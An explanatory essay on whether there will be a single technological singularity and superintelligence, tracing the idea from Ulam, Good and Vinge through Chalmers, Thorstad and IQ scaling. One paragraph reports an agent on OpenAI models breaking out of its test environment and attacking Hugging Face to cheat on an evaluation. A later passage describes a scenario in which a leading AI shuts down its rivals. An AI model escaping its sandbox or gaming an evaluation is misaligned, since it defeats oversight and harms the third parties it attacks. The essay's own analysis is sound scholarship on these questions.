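# Whether there will be one technological singularity and one superintelligence

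## What "the singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier ways of predicting it fail. In the best-known version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, and that machine designs a better one. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so machine intelligence rises rapidly in an "intelligence explosion" that ends in a superintelligence far beyond human ability. Writers usually speak of "the" singularity and "the" superintelligence, as though there could be only one of each. Critics doubt this, some because they hold that a level of intelligence means something only in comparison with a particular population, and others because they think there may be several explosions or none.

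For decades the singularity was discussed mostly by science-fiction writers and a few researchers, but in 2026 business leaders took up the idea. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said that it is here, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says humanity is in its "foothills". The Collisons also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They are right that it is fuzzy, because these people do not all mean the same thing by it.

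### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science and who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject and did not mention thinking machines. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own, but Ulam did not say which of them used the word. "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term that would have come easily to either man. It means a point near which a function does not approach any value, finite or infinite.

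The idea that machines would surpass people came from other sources. Alan Turing, in a 1951 passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

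Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected Ulam's word with Good's machine. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, Vinge dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming change to the center of a black hole, where space-time is so knotted that nobody can see into it. He drew part of his evidence from science fiction, saying that writers could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war to slow progress.

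Physicists use "singularity" for the point of infinite density at the center of a black hole, and "event horizon" for the boundary around it, from which no light returns. The Long Now Foundation, explaining Vinge's metaphor, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity the laws of science and the ability to predict would both break down. Later writers mostly compared the technological singularity to the event horizon instead. That comparison suits the idea better because a traveler can cross the horizon, while an observer outside cannot see what happens next.

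Vinge (1993) gave the full statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, he argued, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran such experiments at much higher speed would leave humans behind in the same way. Vinge listed four routes to such a mind: a computer that "wakes up", a computer network that does so together with its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered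 superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity is Near*, which defined it as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argued that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. From this, according to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), he concluded that there would be roughly twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century instead of one hundred. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans to merge with computers around 2045, so the superhuman minds he foresaw would be partly human.

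### Three senses of the word

By 2007 the word had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written about self-improving AI for years, sorted its users into three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) attributed a modest core claim and a strong one to each school.

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. The strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when changes will happen. Kurzweil is the main example of this school.

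Vinge's school is the event horizon school. Human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form of the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win. *What is the Singularity?* makes a similar point with a bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where anyone can predict that the result will be terrible even though nobody can say when the bomb will go off. So the event horizon, if there is one, may make only some aspects of the future unpredictable.

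The third school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, is the intelligence explosion. It holds that intelligence produces technology, and that technology which raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

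Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the strong horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should stop following the old curve once faster minds do the engineering.

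A person can accept one sense of "the singularity" and reject another. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", but he also made several forecasts. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots at work in the physical world in 2027, and he was confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that progress looks vertical to those facing forward and flat to those looking back, but "it's one smooth curve". He was using the language of the horizon sense to describe acceleration. He also partly agreed with the explosion school, since he thought AI was already speeding up AI research. Someone who agreed with him about the curve but attributed it to more money and chips, with AI adding little to AI research, would accept acceleration and reject both the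 horizon and the explosion.

The distinction helps in interpreting the declarations of 2026. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. In the lecture, printed in the newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models. But he also forecast faster science, citing AI's work in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics as evidence. The Collisons' evidence was commercial. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its company-formation service had more than doubled and that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year. These are signs of acceleration, but they do little to show whether the future has become unpredictable.

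In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. That weekend, an interview appeared in which Altman said that we are now "in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. Jackson said the models had been pursuing a task that people gave them and OpenAI could still shut them down, whereas a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. He was defining the singularity by autonomy, which none of Yudkowsky's schools does, so he and Altman could disagree about whether it has begun even if they agreed on every fact about the incident.

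### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Many AI safety researchers have replaced "singularity" with narrower terms because people have used the word inconsistently. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, notes this inconsistency and says the field now uses the word less.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name: a mind that is far better than people at almost every kind of mental work that matters. This excludes a computer that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else, and a system that is only slightly better than people at everything. Anyone who calls a system superintelligent also has to say whether it surpasses individual humans or humanity collectively. Good's machine had to surpass any individual, however clever. Kahn, describing the same tradition, writes of AI exceeding humanity's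 collective intelligence. That is a much stricter standard, because a machine could outdo every scientist individually and still achieve less than all of them working together.

Vinge had already distinguished two ways to be superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" would be a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" would be a mind of a better kind. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

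Recursive self-improvement is the feedback process in which AI helps to improve AI, with or without human help. Much of what happens now involves people, though the phrase suggests a program rewriting its own code alone. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with AI, produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Altman described people's use of AI tools to build better AI in 2025 as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and distinguished it from a system that updates itself without human help. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that the software loop will be the quickest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

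An intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement. The process might also produce steady gains, or gains that shrink with each round. Researchers treat speed as a separate question, and call a sudden rise to superintelligence a "hard takeoff" and a gradual one a "soft takeoff." AISafety.info cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers could produce large enough leaps before any self-improvement begins.

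### One event, one level, one system

With this vocabulary it is possible to take apart the prediction of a single singularity with a unique superintelligence. It contains three claims.

"One event" is the claim that the decisive change happens in a single episode and that no comparable episode follows. "One level" is the claim that there is a highest level of intelligence above the human one, so a system that reaches it cannot become more intelligent. "One system" is the claim that a single AI ends up at that level, without equals.

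Each can be true while the others are false. If three rival companies each build a system that outclasses every human expert within the same few months, and nothing as dramatic ever happens again, there will have been one event but three systems. If one company's AI instead pulls ahead of all others over forty years, too gradually for historians to name the decade in which it happened, there will be one system without any single event. And if every superintelligence can build another that surpasses it as far as it surpasses us, there is no highest level, regardless of how many intelligence explosions have occurred or how many systems are running.

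The founders of the idea did not fully commit themselves to one singularity and one superintelligence. Good's title refers to the first ultraintelligent machine, but his abstract describes ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, designing all later ones. Vinge wrote of "entities" and described four ways they might arise. Kurzweil, in consecutive paragraphs, called the singularity "a transforming event" and "a future period". The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who spent years collecting essays for and against the idea, found similar inconsistency across the literature. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) lists among the unsettled questions whether the singularity is an event or a period and whether it is unique or there have been others. He concluded that all the careful accounts share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These elements do not imply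 a single event or a single system, since an accelerating, discontinuous rise to superintelligence could happen twice, or to a dozen systems at once.

Eden also reports that the lack of agreement on such basic questions cast doubt on whether the notion was coherent at all. Calling a prediction incoherent is different from calling it unlikely, because it means that nothing could count as the prediction coming true. An example is the prediction that a mathematician will write down the largest whole number next year, since adding one to any number gives a larger one. The prediction that a fair coin will land heads a hundred times in a row tomorrow is coherent, because we know what that would look like, even though the odds against it are about 10<sup>30</sup> to one. Evidence can raise or lower the odds of an unlikely prediction, but an incoherent one has to be reworded or dropped, whatever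 the evidence.

Some predictions look incoherent only because they leave out a necessary detail. "The tallest building will open in March" can't be judged true or false until the speaker names the city, and then it is an ordinary forecast. Vinge supplied at least part of the detail his prediction needed by describing what would happen if it failed. In that case, hardware improvement levels off because people cannot automate the design work, machines become very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up", and the result is a golden age that is also an end of progress. The claim that there will be one event also needs a rule for telling one event from two. The claim that there will be one level needs a scale that has a top, and the claim that there will be one system needs a rule for whether a thousand copies of the same model count as one system or a thousand.

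## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good's argument takes up only a few lines, and most later defenders of an intelligence explosion start from it. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
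3. So once somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the conclusion unquestionable, but his definition does not justify the words "and so on". It compares the machine with people, so it guarantees only that the machine designs better than people do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) extended the argument by one round. He reasoned that a better designer than humans can make something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine humans can make. Humans made the ultraintelligent machine, so it can make a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning covers the next round only if the new machine is also a better designer than its maker, which no definition guarantees. That requires the assumption that more intelligence brings more skill at designing intelligence,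 and much of the dispute since 1965 has been about this assumption.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers split the climb into stages. "AI", in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are, roughly:

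1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. So his conclusion would still be true if progress from human level to superintelligence took most of a lifetime, which is slower than most people imagine when they hear "explosion".

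Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because then the argument could hardly fail. The third premise would be false if machines above human level were unable to build better ones, but not merely because a treaty banned building them. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try one, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers thought that unwillingness or deliberate prevention was the most likely thing to stop an explosion. His argument is therefore mainly about what machines could do,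 and someone can accept all of it and still think an explosion is unlikely.

Chalmers gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might behave intelligently but understand nothing. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence by behavior alone, since a machine with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Some critics of the explosion no longer contest this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and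 disputes what is supposed to follow.

### Getting past human level

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on the idea of an "extendible method", a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. But people can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expected AI+ soon after any AI made by programming, machine learning or artificial evolution.

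In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. He accused Chalmers of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. A system that learns to recognize speech does not thereby learn how to improve its learning algorithm, and in 2016 every improvement to deep learning had come from human researchers. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning, and average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over a century.

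Roman Yampolskiy (2017), another computer scientist, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He replied that a superintelligence by definition outdoes humans in every domain, including AI research. But a machine could be better than anyone at AI research and still find only small improvements, if small ones are all that remain. Yampolskiy more or less admitted this, calling Walsh's point probably the strongest of the objections, because nobody knows how much room for improvement there is.

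Walsh's evidence is now out of date, though. AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, so the ability to do tasks and the ability to improve AI go together to some extent. The comparison with people was never very strong, since nobody can copy a good brain or edit its wiring. Yampolskiy lists copying and editing among the advantages of software.

Walsh also saw no reason for the runaway to begin at human-level intelligence, since Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they had believed. He asked whether defenders meant the level of the average person or of the smartest person who ever lived. Some defenders answer that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to build a machine cleverer than themselves, and if they do build one, it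 may not be clever enough to set off a runaway.

Yampolskiy answered that human thought crosses a real threshold, because a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a universal Turing machine can. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could do that too, and nobody expects laptops to start an intelligence explosion.

The argument should concede that human level is not special. The relevant threshold is the point at which machines can do the work of whoever is improving machines, and so far that has mostly been people. In an earlier paper, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Chalmers allowed that the process could begin far below human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the process required far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. He pointed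 out that natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human beings, though it may have gone through 10<sup>30</sup> organisms or more. The threshold could also be higher than human level. Yampolskiy noted that programmers have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it makes them intelligent.

Walsh was right that the argument cannot show, by itself, that people can start an intelligence explosion. A reader commenting on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that humans must be close to the stupidest creatures that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, intelligence could rise far above ours. But the reader assumed that we can design something smarter than ourselves, which Walsh doubted.

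### Whether each gain pays for the next

Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by mathematical induction. Let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first AI+, let AI<sub>0</sub> be whoever built it, and let δ be the margin by which AI<sub>1</sub> is more intelligent than its builder. Suppose that every system in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ. Then the series never ends and eventually reaches AI++. Even an endless series of increases can add up to very little, so Chalmers suggested treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough.

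The induction depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain, that to a 2.5% gain, and so on, then intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many machines are built. Walsh likewise argued that a system might improve itself forever without doubling its intelligence.

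Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … That is true, but this series takes more than 10<sup>43</sup> terms to reach 100. Gains that shrink like this would produce an explosion only if the generations also became extremely short. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that the fastest kind of growth would probably end once generations could not get any shorter.

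Chalmers offered little evidence for proportionality. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easiest, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds. He also objected that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

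Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms, asking what return a system gets when it uses its cognitive ability to gain more of it, for example by buying computing power or finding better algorithms. His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A reactor's k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The level rose so slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

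If k for AI is well below 1, the result is what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle". Each small gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve only a little more than one copy would. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and each system contributes only a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

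Yudkowsky expected k to be far above 1. He argued that brains had not become drastically harder to improve, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People also built science and industry without being able to reinvest the proceeds in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. These are reasons to think that k could be high, but they don't give its value, and the evolution of brains is only indirect evidence about how well a program can improve software.

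### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of the average human. He thinks a claim this strong needs very strong evidence, because growth that looks explosive often levels off. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted the growth of the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

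He gives several reasons to expect machine intelligence to level off too. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and they kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more.

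Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. There are also physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Finally, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, and found that in all five, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

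Thorstad also used the figures on chips against Bostrom. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the growth rate of machine intelligence as design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposed that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and supported this by imagining that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. In fact the effort grew greatly, so the history of chips suggests that the difficulty has been rising.

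Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, because the supply of research can grow too. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research the AI can do in a month. Then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an explosion already allow for diminishing returns. His examples from medicine and farming also differ from AI, since a new drug does not discover other drugs.

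A commenter on Harris's summary made a similar point using economic models. In these models, growth can accelerate without limit despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can replace human workers and the proceeds can pay for more AI. A defender of Thorstad's paper replied that the paper treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to ask for a strong argument, not as decisive. In the defender's view, nobody has yet supplied such an argument.

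Other readers thought Thorstad overstated the problem of bottlenecks, because AI developers can often substitute one input for another. If they run short of data, for example, they can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. This objection is good where substitutes exist, but less convincing for chip factories, which take years to build.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and, for AI safety, nearly as worrying. For the strong version they built a mathematical model, which assumes by default that doubling computing power doubles the amount of AI research. A critic objected that copies of one AI, unlike newly hired researchers, all share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of Ava, a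 hypothetical talented researcher, would begin alike but could retrain and think of new things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few extra Avas would be worth having, but expected a company staffed entirely by them to be a "groupthink factory".

They may both be right, since the answer probably depends on the number of copies. The evidence on returns doesn't settle the question either. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite an estimate of how many times the efficiency of software for linear programming, a standard type of optimization, doubles when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate only if this number were above 1. The 90% interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so progress could either accelerate or fizzle out.

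*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but takes seriously the chance that self-improvement will change AI's capabilities enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. That seems about right. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt that growth would stay explosive over many orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show that the first few rounds of self-improvement would be slow.

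### What would make it one

Neither Good's premises nor Chalmers's limit the number of explosions or superintelligences. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, which is true whether one machine or ten thousand reach that level, in one explosion or several. Good came closest to implying uniqueness when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Many writers leave out this proviso, though *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes it. Good meant that people could then leave inventing to machines, which doesn't rule out somebody else building another.

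To conclude that there will be only one explosion, we have to assume that the process does not stall and start again later. Yudkowsky described how simple self-improving programs could take off and then all get stuck at about the same point, somewhere below the intelligence of a mouse. If one of them got past that point years later and improved rapidly, historians could reasonably count two explosions. We also have to assume that nobody starts a separate explosion elsewhere, perhaps because the first is over too quickly or because the leader prevents it.

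A single superintelligence requires more than an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky leaned toward a single winner and listed conditions that would produce one. In his scenario, the leading projects keep their research secret, and their designs differ too much for one AI to use another's improvements. One project makes the crucial breakthrough alone. Its AI stays a single unified system as it spreads over more hardware, and a seven-day lead grows large enough for it to shut down its rivals. The outcome is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

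If AIs can trade their improvements instead, those that fall behind catch up. Yudkowsky compared this with China, whose economy was growing faster than Australia's because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. But early humans kept pulling ahead of chimpanzees, who could not acquire human genes. He added that large enough returns would produce a single winner regardless of other conditions. For example, if some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would find it within those five seconds. He admitted that he did not find this example plausible.

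*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* observes that people often infer a singleton from self-improvement, because an AI that improves itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals. The paper objects that this inference needs a further condition, since speed alone is not enough if rivals can share in the gains. Chalmers's premises don't guarantee speed either, because they allow decades for each step. Nor did he assume there would be only one AI+. He considered the possibility that an AI+ determined to build greater ones would be subject to control by other AI+ systems unless it came first.

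Taken literally, his induction rules out a highest level of intelligence, since every system in the series creates a better one. Chalmers allowed for a shorter series of perhaps a hundred rounds, in which case the argument doesn't establish whether there is a highest level. Anyone who believes there is one needs a separate argument, most likely based on the physical limits that Walsh and Thorstad use against the explosion.

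### Where the argument needs a common scale

Part of the argument doesn't require a scale of intelligence. We can find out whether a machine designs better chips than a team of engineers by testing the chips. Good's definition requires only comparisons of this kind. The machine he defines outperforms every person at every intellectual activity, so we don't have to weigh one skill, such as chess, against another, such as chemistry.

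The difficulty begins when we compare the machines with one another. If a new system is better than its maker at mathematics but worse at managing people, whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. Chalmers also has to compare the sizes of gaps in intelligence, not just rank systems, to say that a gain is proportionate or that AI++ is as far above us as we are above mice. A critic who heard him present the argument as a talk complained, in a post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the definitions rely on a measure of intelligence that Chalmers only assumes exists.

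Whether there is an explosion can depend on how intelligence is measured. Suppose four generations of machines fail on a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the problems on a test. They score 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 if the measure is the percentage of problems solved. The gains halve each time, and no later machine can score above 100. The same machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 if the measure is the average number of problems per failure, and that score can keep doubling forever. Walsh remarked that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, and he asked readers to keep to measures that fit their intuitions.

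Critics of the argument also need to specify a scale for intelligence. Thorstad noted that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He found this implausible, and asked anyone who believes it to say what is being measured and why it should bring a matching increase in the ability to design AI. But his own evidence of linear gains includes chess and Go ratings on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in a player's rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

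Chalmers also tried to replace "intelligence" with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. H is some capacity we care about that rises with G, though perhaps much more slowly. For instance, G might be programming ability and H the ability to solve scientific problems. If people can build a system with more G than they have, both capacities will explode unless a defeater prevents it.

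This is an improvement because it replaces one vague question about intelligence with separate questions about particular abilities. An explosion in programming ability might lead to better science without leading to better diplomacy, and Chalmers doubted that it would greatly increase a system's capacity to be happy. But the word "proportionately" remains, so G must still be measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful, and the four test-taking machines raise the same problem for programming ability as for intelligence.

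Yudkowsky preferred to talk about results. He thought that if something could build a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure that captures a star's energy, it made little difference whether anyone called it intelligent. Such a prediction can be tested without a scale of intelligence, since people could see whether the sphere had been built. It also leaves open whether the builder is at a higher level of intelligence than its rivals or has only had more time and materials.

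## Intelligence as a rank within a reference population

IQ, the best-known scale of intelligence, measures rank. Your weight can be measured without comparing you with anyone else, but your IQ score depends on how other people did on the same test. Words like "superhuman" and "superintelligent" may also describe rank relative to a group of people. If they do, anyone predicting when machines will become superintelligent must first specify which people the machines have to outperform.

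### How IQ works

A test publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a group of people chosen to represent the population. Each of them gets a raw score, which is roughly the number of correct answers. The publisher then converts raw scores to a scale on which the sample's mean is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 15. In the simplest version,

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) / (sample standard deviation).

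Test publishers usually convert raw scores to percentiles and then use a bell curve to convert those to IQs, but this gives the same result as rescaling the raw scores directly if they already follow a bell curve.

Suppose your raw score on an IQ test is 60. In a population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, you are one standard deviation above average, so your IQ is 115 and you did better than about 84% of people. The same answers would give you an IQ of 85 in a population with a mean of 70 and the same standard deviation, and you would have done better than about 16% of people.

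For much of the twentieth century, national average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Test publishers periodically test a new sample and set its average to 100, so the same answers get a lower score each time. After fifty years at that rate, answers that once scored 100 score 85. Average IQ shows a rise only when everyone is scored against the old norms, just as wages from different decades have to be compared in one year's dollars.

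The bell curve also assigns a rarity to each score. An IQ of 190 is six standard deviations above the mean, which is about one person in a billion, or eight people alive today. An IQ of 200 is about one in 76 billion, and Warne points out in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean* that 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. He traces the famous scores above 200 to legend or to an older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. By that method, a six-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. A score's rarity also depends on the test's standard deviation. Some tests use 16 instead of 15, which makes a score of 200 about one in 4.9 billion according to a table in *Visualising brightness*, so one or two living people might have it.

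No ordinary test could identify them. The fourth edition of the Wechsler test for adults stops at 160, a score that about one person in 31,600 would reach on a bell curve. The publisher set the test's norms using a sample of 2,200 people, and we would expect only one person at that level in about fourteen samples of that size. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 160 Mean* notes that everyone at or above the ceiling gets the same score. The norms also rest on few people at somewhat lower scores. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 180 Mean* reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the sample for the Wechsler children's test had any composite score of 150 or more.

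An IQ of 1000, which people sometimes imagine a machine having, would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 10<sup>784</sup>. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no real population could be large enough to include someone of that rank. Eden described superintelligence as the level at which traditional measures become ineffective or meaningless, and IQ does become meaningless there. But this is a limitation of IQ, and a machine could still have a definite level of intelligence that IQ can't measure.

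IQ scores are also harder to interpret for machines than for people, even when the scores are ordinary. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few puzzles because different mental abilities tend to go together in humans, but they may not go together in the same way in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that excellent performance on an IQ test does not justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities beyond the test. A machine that scores 150 has done better on the test than about 99.96% of people, but we need other evidence to know what else it can do.

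### Which people an AI has to beat

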